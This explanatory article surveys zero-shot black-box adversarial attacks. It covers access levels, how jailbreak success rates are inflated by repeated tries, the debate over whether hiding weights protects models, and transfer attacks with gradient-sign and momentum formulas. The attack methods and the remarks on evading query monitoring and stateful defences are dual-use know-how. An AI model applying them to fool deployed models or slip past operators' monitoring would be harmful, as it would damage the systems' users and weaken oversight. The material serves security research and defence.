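# Zero-shot black-box adversarial attacks by human researchers, and the limits of hiding a model's weights

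## What counts as a zero-shot black-box attack

An adversarial attack on a machine learning model is an attempt to make the model fail by choosing its input. The attack is black-box if the attacker does not have the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model computes. It is zero-shot if the attacker does not tune it on that model before using it. Research on such attacks goes back to about 2014, and most of it concerns image classifiers. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) collects 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers alone. Many developers keep their weights secret and expect this to give them some protection. Security engineers use the term "security by obscurity" for this kind of protection, which depends on the attacker not knowing how the system works.

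Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert, won 14 of 15 games on the online server KGS against JBXKata005, a custom version of the strong public Go program KataGo. JBXKata005 was the strongest program available to play on KGS at the time, and programs of this class normally beat the best human professionals. Pelrine played without software help and had neither access to the program's weights nor a large stock of its games to study. He belonged to the team of Wang, Gleave and colleagues, which had trained another program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). Pelrine worked out that program's strategy from records of its games and played it himself. The attack therefore required no inside access to JBXKata005, but it did require considerable access to KataGo. Whether it counts as an attack "without access" depends on which of these two models is meant, and the literature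 is not consistent about that.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model make a mistake that a person would not. The usual illustration is a photograph of a dog with faint noise added, which a classifier mislabels even though a person still sees a dog.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, give the standard formal version. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns a label. The loss, ℓ(f(x), y), is a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is when the true label is y. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large:

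maximise ℓ(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change to the input, ‖δ‖ is its size by some measure, and ε is the budget, the largest size the rules allow. By one common measure, no pixel value may change by more than ε. The budget is meant to keep the right answer the same. With no limit on δ, the attacker could replace the dog with a cat, and the model would be correct to answer "cat".

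The budget does not fit other kinds of system well. Pelrine made ordinary legal moves, and nobody measured their distance from "normal" ones. Similarly, a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, can be as long and strange as the attacker likes. Other constraints replace ε in these cases, such as the rules of the game or the requirement that the answer actually serve the forbidden request.

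Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen beforehand. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the best untargeted attack does at least as well as the best targeted attack on the same inputs and with the same budget. A figure for one kind is therefore a poor guide to the other. A universal attack uses a single change or piece of text that works on many inputs or requests.

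To solve the maximisation the attacker wants the gradient. For each number in the input, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose a little, which amounts to a list of directions in which to push. The simplest method that uses it is the fast gradient sign method, which Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, write as

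x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ(x))

where ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient and "sign" keeps only its direction, up or down, for each number. Every pixel value moves by the full budget in whichever direction hurts. Iterated versions take many smaller steps, recompute the gradient after each, and trim the result whenever it leaves the budget.

An attacker normally needs the weights to calculate the gradient. In the simplest model, which computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, raising x₁ by a small amount raises the score by w₁ times that amount, so the gradient of the score is the list of weights. This model also shows why tiny changes can have a large effect. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If the weights have an average size of 0.1 and the attacker moves every number by 0.05 in the harmful direction, the score shifts by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 15, although no single pixel has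 changed much. A deep network stacks many layers of this sort with a non-linear step between them, and calculating its gradient means working back through the layers and multiplying by the weights at each one.

An attacker without the weights of the target model, the model they want to make fail, can still use gradients in two ways. They can estimate the target's gradient by sending it many slightly different inputs and observing how its outputs change. Or they can calculate the exact gradient of a surrogate model, whose weights they have, and hope that the resulting attack also works on the target. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was built on.

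### Levels of access

An attacker who holds the target's weights is a white-box attacker and can calculate everything described so far. Without the weights, an attacker can at most run the model on any input and read the full set of scores it assigns to the possible answers. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside an encrypted enclave, where the attacker can query it without limit but cannot read its weights. Commercial services usually reveal less. Many return scores for only the few most likely labels, and others return only the final label, as when a face recognition system reports a match or no match.

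An attacker with still less access cannot query the target at all. A malware writer, for example, may have to get past a victim's detection system without being able to test the malware on it first. This attacker may still know quite a lot. In *Adversarial Example Games* (2020), the attacker sends no queries but has a relevant dataset and knows what class of models the target belongs to.

The last step removes the training data too. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020) allows the attacker no queries, parameters or training data, only at most a few dozen examples from the same problem domain. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains why the number has to be small. With as many samples as the target's developer had, the attacker could train a surrogate much like the target, so withholding the training data would no longer limit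 the attack.

This order ranks access levels by how much information the attacker gets, which doesn't always predict how well an attack works. Suya and colleagues built an attack that uses the score of the top label and gave it up to 100,000 queries per attempt. It clearly beat the earlier attack designed for that setting but mostly lost to an attack that uses only the label, because nobody had yet worked out how to use the extra information well. Suya and colleagues found only one earlier attack designed for that level of access, although it is the level a customer of a commercial image service is most likely to have.

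The attacker's access to data needs separate attention because it is easy to overlook. Suya and colleagues grade it by overlap with the target's training data (none, partial or complete), and they point out that an attacker who downloads a ready-made surrogate also benefits from the data used to train it. Miller and Vosoughi describe their setting as "zero-knowledge, zero-access", yet they trained their surrogates on the same public image collections as their targets. As recently as 2026, *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* noted that many transfer attacks assume data as good as the victim's own training set.

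### Weights, queries and tuning

The term "black-box" often covers three different questions: whether the attacker sees the weights, whether the attacker sends the target any input before the real attack, and whether the attacker adjusts the attack based on how this particular target behaves. It helps to separate these questions because their answers can vary independently. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly separates an attacker's knowledge from the attacker's capabilities in its official taxonomy.

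| Attack | Has the target's weights | Queries the target beforehand | Tunes the attack on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack on the target itself | yes | no need to | yes |
| Search guided by the target's answers | no | yes | yes |
| Ready-made attack, repeated unchanged until it works | no | yes, from the second try on | no |
| Attack built on a surrogate and sent once | no | no | no |

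A zero-query black-box attack is automatically untuned, because an attacker with neither weights nor queries has no information from the target to tune on. An untuned attack can still use many queries, as when someone takes a jailbreak from a public list and sends it unchanged to a new language model twenty times. A borderline case is an attacker who tries fifty ready-made prompts and keeps the one that works. This is a mild form of tuning because the attacker uses the target's answers to choose a prompt, even though none of the prompts are rewritten.

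Chen and colleagues do not distinguish zero-shot from zero-query attacks. They divide black-box attacks into query-based attacks, which send a sequence of inputs to the model, and zero-query attacks, which the attacker prepares entirely offline, but they later call the offline kind "zero-shot". This is harmless in their setting, because the attacker builds one image on a surrogate and submits it once. With language models, where trying again takes almost no effort, treating the terms as equivalent obscures what matters most to a defender, which is whether the attacker developed the attack by querying the target. A service that monitors incoming queries has some chance of noticing an attack under construction, but no chance if the attacker builds it elsewhere. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the defence they propose.

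Papers disagree about what to call an attacker who never queries the target, but collects data resembling its training data, trains a surrogate on that data, and sends the target inputs that fool the surrogate. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) calls this attack grey-box. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) calls it black-box and describes it as the most realistic case. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) calls the attacker "blind" and uses "black-box" for one who can query the target. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) uses "non-adaptive black-box" for nearly the same attack.

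Papers differ on what to call an attack in which the attacker can query the target. Chen and colleagues call it black-box when the adversary can submit any input and learn its label while the weights stay private. Wang and colleagues, several of whom worked at the AI safety research organisation FAR AI, call it gray-box when the attacker can run the victim's network on any input without reading its weights. They describe transfer to a victim the attacker has not seen as "an extreme case of a black-box attack", and they call this transfer "zero-shot" when their trained program plays Go programs it did not play in training. *Wild Patterns* (2017) applies even "zero-knowledge" to attackers who query the target and who, as the survey notes, in effect also know something about the training data.

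These labels can mislead readers. Someone who reads that black-box attacks succeed might conclude that a model no outsider can query is vulnerable, even though the attacker in the experiment sent the target tens of thousands of inputs. Someone else might dismiss a transfer result as "only grey-box" even though the attacker never interacted with the target.

From here on, black-box means the attacker does not have the target's weights or internal values, whether or not they can query it. Gray-box means the attacker can run the target's network directly on any input but cannot read its weights. A customer who types into a chat service and sees only the finished reply is a black-box attacker with queries. Zero-query means the attacker sent the target nothing before the attack. Zero-shot means the attacker did not tune the attack to the target, or to the task if that is also new. The term comes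 from machine learning, where it describes a model that handles a task without having had examples of it.

"By human researchers" covers any person who designs or carries out an attack, with or without software. That includes a programmer who writes a search procedure and leaves it running on a surrogate for a week, as well as someone who types prompts by hand. In the Go case, people wrote software that discovered the weakness, and a different person exploited it. An AI system that picks its own target and devises its own attack does not count.

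### Success rates and the number of attempts

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the failure the attacker wanted. What counts as an attempt is fairly clear for an image submitted once. It is less clear for language models, because most of them generate text partly at random and can respond differently to the same prompt each time. Researchers often count a request as a success if any one of several responses to it succeeds. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the reported rate is then a share of requests rather than responses.

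If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a prompt works 5% of the time, the chance that it fails twenty times in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that it works at least once in twenty tries is about 64%. One study could accurately report this prompt as a 5% attack and another as a 64% attack, so neither figure means much without the number of tries.

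Unequal numbers of tries have distorted published comparisons. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier study in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and a rival 31% against the same version of Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. The winning method drew 392 responses to each request and kept the best, while the rival drew only one. A method with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent a smaller Llama 2 model 160 plain requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. Earlier researchers had reported 31% when they sent each plain request once, and 88% for their best jailbreak with about 50 tries. The two teams judged success differently,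 so these figures are only roughly comparable. Still, much of the jailbreak's apparent advantage may have come from the extra tries.

The formula assumes the same p for every request. Suppose an attack works on 5% of 100 requests when the attacker tries each once. If every request has a 5% chance, twenty tries each will break about 64 of them. If the attack always works on five requests and never on the other 95, twenty tries will still break only five. Both cases have the same single-try success rate, so nobody can safely convert that rate into a rate for many tries, or the other way round. When Chouldechova and colleagues made the model's answers more random, the average success rate for a single try stayed at around 20% over most of the range, but the rate for the best of 49 tries climbed because more requests had gone from practically no chance to a small one.

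Success rates also depend on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open-weight models. Translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when a reply only had to contain no refusal phrase. When a second language model judged whether the reply was a specific and convincing answer, the rate was 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the final replies from one model and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. Repeating requests fared better under the stricter judge. The smaller Llama 2 model refused all 50 plain requests when asked once, but after 100 tries at each, the stricter judge counted half of the requests as successes.

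The number of attempts also matters for secrecy, because every failed attempt on the target is also a query to it. An attacker who succeeds on the twentieth try has already seen nineteen responses, whether or not they used them. A claim that an attack is zero-query can therefore rest only on how often it works on the first try. At most the first of Pelrine's fifteen games against JBXKata005 was zero-query in this sense, and even during that game the program was responding to each of his moves.

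## Three views of what hiding a model's weights achieves

Pelrine's win over JBXKata005 is consistent with three views of what hiding a model's weights achieves. Pelrine won without the weights, which suggests that hiding them achieves little. A defender of secrecy could answer that it failed only because KataGo, a close relative of JBXKata005, was public. A security engineer might think both sides are arguing about the wrong thing, since someone who just wanted JBXKata005 to lose could have tried to break into the computer it ran on.

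Researchers defend all three views, and some defend more than one. The dispute is only about withholding weights to stop outsiders from making a model fail. Developers also withhold weights to prevent others from copying or retraining their models.

### Secrecy adds little

The oldest version of this view comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, published six rules for military ciphers. One of them was that a cipher should not need secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The modern version, called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if everything about it is public except the key, a short piece of secret data. Enemies capture equipment, bribe staff and take software apart, so a secret built into every copy of a machine tends to come out. If only a key leaks, the users can choose another one, which is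 much easier than inventing a new design and distributing it to everybody.

The principle allows designers to keep secrets, but only ones they can easily replace. A developer could therefore claim to follow it by publishing a model's architecture and training method and withholding only the weights, which would serve as the key.

Weights make a poor key. Users can replace a leaked key in seconds, but a developer has to retrain the model to replace leaked weights. Even retraining may not help, because a model trained on the same data by the same method can end up with the same fault, whereas a new random key is unrelated to the old one.

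A key also has to be exactly right. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38, and with a good cipher a guess with one wrong bit is as useless as any other wrong guess. An attacker on a model needs only a direction that harms the target, and the gradient of a surrogate with quite different weights may provide one. *Evaluating the Vulnerabilities in ML systems in terms of adversarial attacks* (2023) concludes that a surrogate makes the distinction between full knowledge and black-box access "far less relevant". A model also leaks information about its weights through ordinary use. Cryptographers design ciphers so that nobody can learn anything useful about the key from the encrypted messages, but ordinary classifiers have no such protection, and an attacker with enough queries can estimate a classifier's gradient from its answers.

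FAR AI took this position in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay about AI systems that might exploit other AI systems. "We can't rely on security by obscurity", it reads, and the reason it gives is the record of human researchers. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Every current model that performs a non-trivial task has faults that a moderately resourced attacker can exploit.
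2. Human researchers have carried out many zero-shot black-box attacks.
3. A more capable attacker could do what those researchers did, and might be more creative.
4. Therefore nobody should rely on the attacker's ignorance of the model.

FAR AI calls the claim about universal faults its best guess and says it knew of no system that had withstood a well-resourced attack. It cites image classifiers, language models and Go programs as evidence.

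A more capable attacker can be expected to match human researchers only if it has at least as much information as they had. We can infer little from Pelrine's success about how a far better Go player would do with neither the game records that Pelrine studied nor a copy of KataGo.

Skill can sometimes make up for missing information. It can't help anyone guess a random 128-bit key, but it could help a great deal in attacking a model with hidden weights if separately trained models tend to have the same faults. A capable attacker could then train their own model, study how it fails and predict how the target will fail. Whether skill can make up for not having the weights therefore depends on whether models share faults, however intelligent we assume the attacker to be.

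FAR AI's essay contains evidence on both sides. The program trained against KataGo won only about 3% of its games against two other Go programs, but a Go player on the team frequently beat one of them after a few games of trial and error. Even at a 3% success rate, an attacker would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty independent tries, so a low transfer rate protects a defender only if something limits the number of tries. FAR AI expected that restricting what an attacking system knows could help.

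The claim that nobody should rely on secrecy also does not imply that secrecy adds little. Researchers mostly publish the attacks that worked, so the published attacks don't give a success rate. They can still show that secrecy is insufficient, which is what FAR AI claimed. To show that secrecy adds little, someone would have to find that attackers without the weights do nearly as well as attackers with them.

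Some older work on defences suggests the same. Around 2018, several teams proposed defences that made a model's gradient useless to an attacker but left the underlying errors in place. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes how to get around seven of nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Those attackers had the weights, so this is only a parallel. The FAR AI essay cites a closer case. In 2017, Papernot and colleagues found that one kind of training protected models from typical gradient attacks but left them highly vulnerable to adversarial examples transferred from another model. For an attacker using the typical methods, a surrogate model was more useful than the target's own gradient.

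### Secrecy gives partial protection

Cryptographers can assume that an attacker knows everything but the key, because they have ciphers that remain secure under that assumption. Machine learning researchers have no comparable defense. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, described about nine thousand papers on adversarial examples written over a decade. On a standard test with small images, the best accuracy under attack rose steadily until about 2020 and then levelled off. Carlini suggested that researchers may have chosen too hard a problem by assuming an attacker with full access to the model. If nobody can yet meet Kerckhoffs's standard, developers have to consider weaker protections, such as withholding the weights.

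Carlini also demonstrated how much full access helps an attacker. When the developers of one defence, published at a top security conference, tested it with an attack that followed the gradient to make the classifier less accurate, the classifier became more accurate. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the direction of the search, and accuracy fell from 92% on normal images to 5% under attack. An attacker who has the weights can run this kind of search as often as they like without anyone else knowing.

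In its strongest form the case for secrecy is this:

1. Nobody knows how to make a useful model that reliably withstands an attacker who has its weights.
2. An attacker without the weights must either build the attack on another model or develop it by querying the target.
3. Attacks built on another model often fail on the target.
4. Developing an attack on the target takes many queries, and an operator who runs the model on its own servers can watch them, limit them, ban the sender or change the model.
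5. Therefore withholding the weights lowers the attacker's chance of success and raises the cost, even though it fixes nothing in the model.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) cites an evaluation as evidence that transfer is unreliable. In that evaluation, attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

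The attack on KataGo assumed that the attacker could train against a fixed victim for millions of time steps. In Dark Reading's *Adversarial AI Attacks Highlight Fundamental Security Issues*, Adam Gleave, one of the main researchers behind the attack, called this reasonable for software that runs on the attacker's own machine, but not for a victim behind an API, the interface through which customers send inputs to a model on someone else's servers. The API's operator might notice the abuse and ban the attacker, or the victim might learn from the games and stop being vulnerable. Gleave added that learning from opponents creates a new risk, because an attacker could deliberately feed the victim misleading games.

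Limits on queries matter because they slow attackers down. At 1,000 queries a day, sending a million takes more than two and a half years. The limit has to apply to each person rather than each account, though, since an attacker with a hundred accounts would need only ten days.

Experience with deployed products supports the emphasis on repeated attempts. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) report on machine learning systems with millions of users. Their attacks seldom worked the first time, even though they had full access to the code and models, including all the parameters. They recommend that a system stop answering after it receives several suspicious inputs.

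This finding supports secrecy only indirectly. The attackers already had the weights and still failed at first, so the operator's control over the running system, not secrecy, would have stopped them. Withholding the weights matters because it makes private practice harder. If attackers have to practise on the target instead, the operator can monitor them, but only imperfectly. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) examines defences that store each customer's past queries and reject new ones that look too similar, and finds that they are not yet secure.

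Gleave's remark is about training an attack, so it does not cover an attack developed beforehand, as Pelrine's was. A game server could have banned a program that played a million games against JBXKata005, but it had no obvious reason to ban a person who played fifteen. Gleave also did not claim that remote access solves the problem, and in the same interview advised people to assume by default that any machine learning system is insecure and to have a person approve its decisions.

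### The weights are the wrong thing to argue about

Researchers once printed a toy turtle that an image classifier took for a gun from every angle. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay first printed in 2020, the security expert Bruce Schneier points out that an attacker could get the same result more easily by hacking into the system and swapping the labels "gun" and "turtle". The software would not detect the swap, and a more robust classifier would not prevent it. Schneier compares this with cryptography, where academics have broken many ciphers but real attackers mostly target the software, computers and people around the cipher, which are much less secure.

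People who hold this view reason from what attackers want:

1. A real attacker wants a result, such as a delivered phishing message, and takes the cheapest route to it.
2. The model is one component of a system that also includes ordinary software, hand-written rules and people.
3. A weakness elsewhere in the system, or a crude trick on the model, is usually cheaper than a calculated adversarial example.
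4. Therefore the secrecy of the weights seldom decides whether an attack succeeds.

Evtimov and colleagues found weaknesses of this sort in the products they examined. Many came from the code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model let an invalid input through, the models after it received data they had not been built to handle and behaved unpredictably. Neither more accurate models nor secret weights would have fixed these faults.

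Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) give the best-known statement of the position in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company that uses a deep learning system to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, which went to human experts for review. Most of these pages differed from everything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues closely examined a small number of the others and found decades-old tricks.

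They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners and the third-placed team both relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Counting queries therefore misses part of the effort an attack takes, because it leaves out the attackers' time.

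This evidence has a selection problem. The company's 9,000 pages were the ones its detector was unsure about. A very good adversarial page would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so it would never enter the sample. Similarly, the incident database can contain only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer cautiously that they cannot prove it yet.

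The position has kept its supporters as the systems have changed. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) comes from Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find their weaknesses. The team found that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better, and that the most effective attacks tend to combine weaknesses in several parts of a system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about software that detects intruders in network traffic. A real attacker has no access to such a detector's gradients and usually no way to query it. The practical attacks are simple changes made without knowledge of the model.

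Both examples can also serve as evidence that secrecy adds little. If a hand-written prompt or a blind change to network traffic makes a model fail, the attacker didn't need the weights. So the observation that real attackers don't compute gradients can mean either that they bypass the model, which makes its weights irrelevant, or that they can make the model fail even when its weights are secret.

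An attacker who calculates no gradients may still need access to a model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients mainly to find the parts of a file where a change will matter most, but suggests that a more realistic attacker would run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. That attacker still has to see how a model responds to each change, and so needs either a surrogate or the ability to query the target.

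Raff and colleagues turn the system-level view into a calculation. They ask when a company should pay for a robust model, meaning one that attackers cannot reliably fool. Such models are usually less accurate on normal inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the company gives up for robustness. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model works, that the robust model does as well on attacks as on anything else, and that all errors cost the same. Leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is then worth having only if

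z < p × A

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the company can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. Few robust models come that close to the ordinary version's accuracy.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. If an error caused by an attacker costs r times as much as an ordinary one, the same reasoning gives

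z < r × p × A / (1 − p + r × p)

With r = 100 and the other numbers unchanged, the limit on z rises to about 48 percentage points, and a robust model would be worth having even if its accuracy fell to 47%. Raff and colleagues accept that costs can differ this much. A bank may recover a loan it approved by mistake, but probably not money that a fraudster has moved to an uncooperative country. Their advice therefore suits a company whose worst case is mild, and applies less to systems where one successful attack could do great damage.

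Their argument also relies on secrecy more than the paper's title suggests. In the 2025 version, Raff and colleagues still rate white-box attacks as impractical for the average company, because the attacker would first have to break in and could then do harm more easily. For example, someone who can secretly alter a patient's scan to fool a diagnostic model could alter the medical record instead. This reasoning doesn't apply when a developer publishes the weights, since the attacker then has them without breaking in. Raff and colleagues recommend robust models mainly when the attacker already has something that secrecy was supposed to protect, either because thieves have taken the company's data or because the company ships the model to users who can take it apart. Their example of a shipped model is an antivirus product, in which researchers found text that made malicious files look harmless.

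Schneier concedes that attacking a model through its inputs is safer than breaking into a network, because the attacker uses the system in the normal way. Such an attack may also be easier to repeat on many targets than hacking computers one at a time. Schneier also expected machine learning security to mature as cryptography had, leaving the surrounding software as the weakest part of the system. The plateau Carlini described is evidence against that expectation, at least for image classifiers. If models stay easy to fool, attacking the model itself may sometimes remain the easiest route.

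### Four questions that divide the views

The claim that hiding a model's weights adds little protection depends mostly on whether separately trained models share faults. It would be stronger if attacks built on one model also worked, on the first try, against models that other teams had trained on different data and with different architectures. If success rates instead fell sharply as the attacker's surrogate model became less like the target, that would support keeping the weights secret. Experiments in which both models are trained on the same images can't settle the question, because a real attacker's surrogate may not resemble the target as closely.

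It is also unclear how often attacks reach deployed systems. A commercial product may resize an image before the model sees it, check the model's answer against other rules, or delay its response so that the sender learns nothing. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and an attacker has to get past all of them. The system-level view would be weaker if there were documented cases in which one adversarial input got through a whole product and benefited the attacker. It would gain support if investigators of real intrusions kept finding that attackers had used stolen passwords and unpatched software, even when they had a good reason to fool the model.

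A reported success means different things depending on how much help the attackers had. If a team succeeded on its first attempt with no queries, no similar model and no training data in common with the target, hiding the weights gave the target no protection. If the team needed thousands of unrestricted queries or a closely related public model, the attack shows only that hiding the weights isn't enough when the developer leaves everything else open. An operator who can limit queries and keep related models private still has a reason to withhold the weights.

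The effect of having the weights is in principle the easiest thing to measure. Researchers could give equally skilled teams the same target, time and definition of success, but give only some of them the weights. A small difference in how often the teams succeed and how much they spend would favour the view that secrecy adds little, while a large difference would favour the view that it protects the model. If the system-level view is right, a team free to attack any part of the product would beat all the others without using the weights.

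## Why an attack built on one model can work on another

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported both the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks and the finding that separately trained models share faults. An image altered to fool one network often fooled another with a different number of layers, and sometimes one that had learned from different images. The changes that fooled a network therefore did not depend only on accidents of its training, such as the random numbers it started from.

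### The discovery of transfer

The most informative test used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Szegedy and colleagues split its 60,000 training images in half. They trained two networks of different designs on one half, and a third network, with the same design as one of the first two, on the other half. Each network misread about 2% of ordinary test images. For each network, the researchers then looked for the smallest change to each test image that would fool it, and showed the altered images to the other two.

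At first, these attacks caused errors on only 5% to 26% of the images when tried on another network, compared with 2% to 3% for random noise of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues then enlarged the changes from about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the two networks trained on the same images, attacks built on one and tested on the other now succeeded 96% of the time in one direction and 98% in the other. Between networks trained on different halves of the training data, the success rate was 22% to 50%. Random noise of the new size still caused errors on fewer than 3% of the images.

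In this test, sharing training data mattered more than sharing a design. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) instead treats transfer between networks with the same design but different data as easier than transfer between different designs. It also describes work by Papernot and colleagues, who transferred attacks between neural networks and quite different kinds of model, such as decision trees. We can infer little from either finding about a target whose developer gathered images independently, because both halves of Szegedy's data came from one collection.

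Success rates of this kind should be compared with the second model's error rate on unaltered images. In another of the MNIST tests, a linear classifier misclassified 22.7% of the images altered to fool a different linear classifier. It already got 21.2% of the unaltered images wrong, so the result shows little transfer.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the gradient-sign method and tested whether images built on an ordinary network also fooled a hardened one, which had been trained on adversarial examples as well. Direct attacks fooled the ordinary network on 89.4% of images and the hardened one on 17.9%. Images built on the ordinary network fooled the hardened one 19.6% of the time, so having the hardened network's weights gave the attacker no advantage with this one-step method, although a stronger method might have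 made better use of them. Images built on the hardened network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time.

### How partial agreement adds up

An attack can transfer between two models that are not very similar. For example, two linear classifiers, A and B, might each multiply 10,000 input numbers by weights of +1 or −1 and add up the results. The attacker has A's weights and may change each input by 0.01. Moving every input in the direction of its weight in A raises A's score by 10,000 × 0.01, or 100.

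Now the attacker gives B the same input. Wherever B's weight has the same sign as A's, the change pushes B's score in the harmful direction, and everywhere else it pushes back. If the weights agree on 60% of inputs, 6,000 pushes work for the attacker and 4,000 against, so B's score shifts by 2,000 × 0.01, or 20. If they agree on 55%, it shifts by 10. For n inputs, a change of ε and a share of agreement q, the rule is

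shift in B's score = ε × n × (2q − 1)

Random noise of the same size shifts either score by only about 1, because its 10,000 pushes of 0.01 go in both directions and mostly cancel. The net effect is typically that of about √10,000, or 100, pushes in one direction.

Suppose B's margin on this input is 15, meaning that B changes its answer once its score has shifted by 15. The attack then fools B at 60% agreement but fails at 55%, and the dividing line is 57.5%. A small difference in how closely two models resemble each other can therefore decide whether an attack works. Margins also vary from image to image, so the same attack will usually transfer for some images and not others.

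The example also shows why it helped to enlarge the changes in the MNIST test. If A has a margin of 15 as well, the smallest change that fools A is 0.0015 per input. At 60% agreement, this shifts B's score by only 3, so an attacker who stops as soon as the surrogate fails has no reason to expect the attack to transfer. The attacker needs 0.0075 to fool B, which is five times the change that fools A. At 55% agreement, the attacker needs ten times that change. Someone who has B's weights needs a much smaller change, so in this example keeping the weights secret forces an attacker to make larger changes but doesn't make the attack impossible.

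### Building an attack on a surrogate

Real networks are not linear, so the direction that increases the surrogate's error changes from point to point. An attacker who follows it too closely exploits quirks that no other model has. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compare this to overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data and then does badly on anything new. The attacker fits an image to the surrogate much as training fits a model to its data. Most later improvements to the method resemble known remedies for overfitting.

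The basic attack is the fast gradient sign method applied to the surrogate's loss, ℓ_A, in one step of the full budget. The repeated version uses smaller steps of size α, and "clip" trims each result to the budget:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ℓ_A(xₜ)))

Repetition makes the attack much more successful on the surrogate but often less successful on other models. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. They used 5,000 images that every network had classified correctly, taken from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 15 out of 255. The table gives success rates for attacks built on one network, Inception v3. The hardened target was trained on adversarial examples made with other networks.

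| Attack built on Inception v3 | Inception v3 itself | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Hardened Inception-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 3.6% |
| Repeated steps | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Repeated, with momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% | 4.7% |
| Repeated, with random resizing | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% | 2.8% |
| Repeated, with both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% | 7.0% |

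**Momentum.** Dong and colleagues add each new gradient to a running total g and follow the total instead of the latest gradient:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ℓ_A(xₜ) / ‖∇ℓ_A(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Dividing by ‖∇ℓ_A(xₜ)‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, prevents one unusually large gradient from dominating. The number μ sets how much of the old total to keep. Transfer was best at about μ = 1, which keeps all of it. If the scaled gradient for one pixel is +2, +1, −1, +2 and −1 in five successive steps, the plain repeated method moves the pixel up, up, down, up and down, finishing one step above where it began. With momentum, the running total is 2, 3, 2, 4 and 3, so the pixel moves up every time. Directions that harm the surrogate only at one particular point tend to cancel out of the total, leaving those that harm it throughout.

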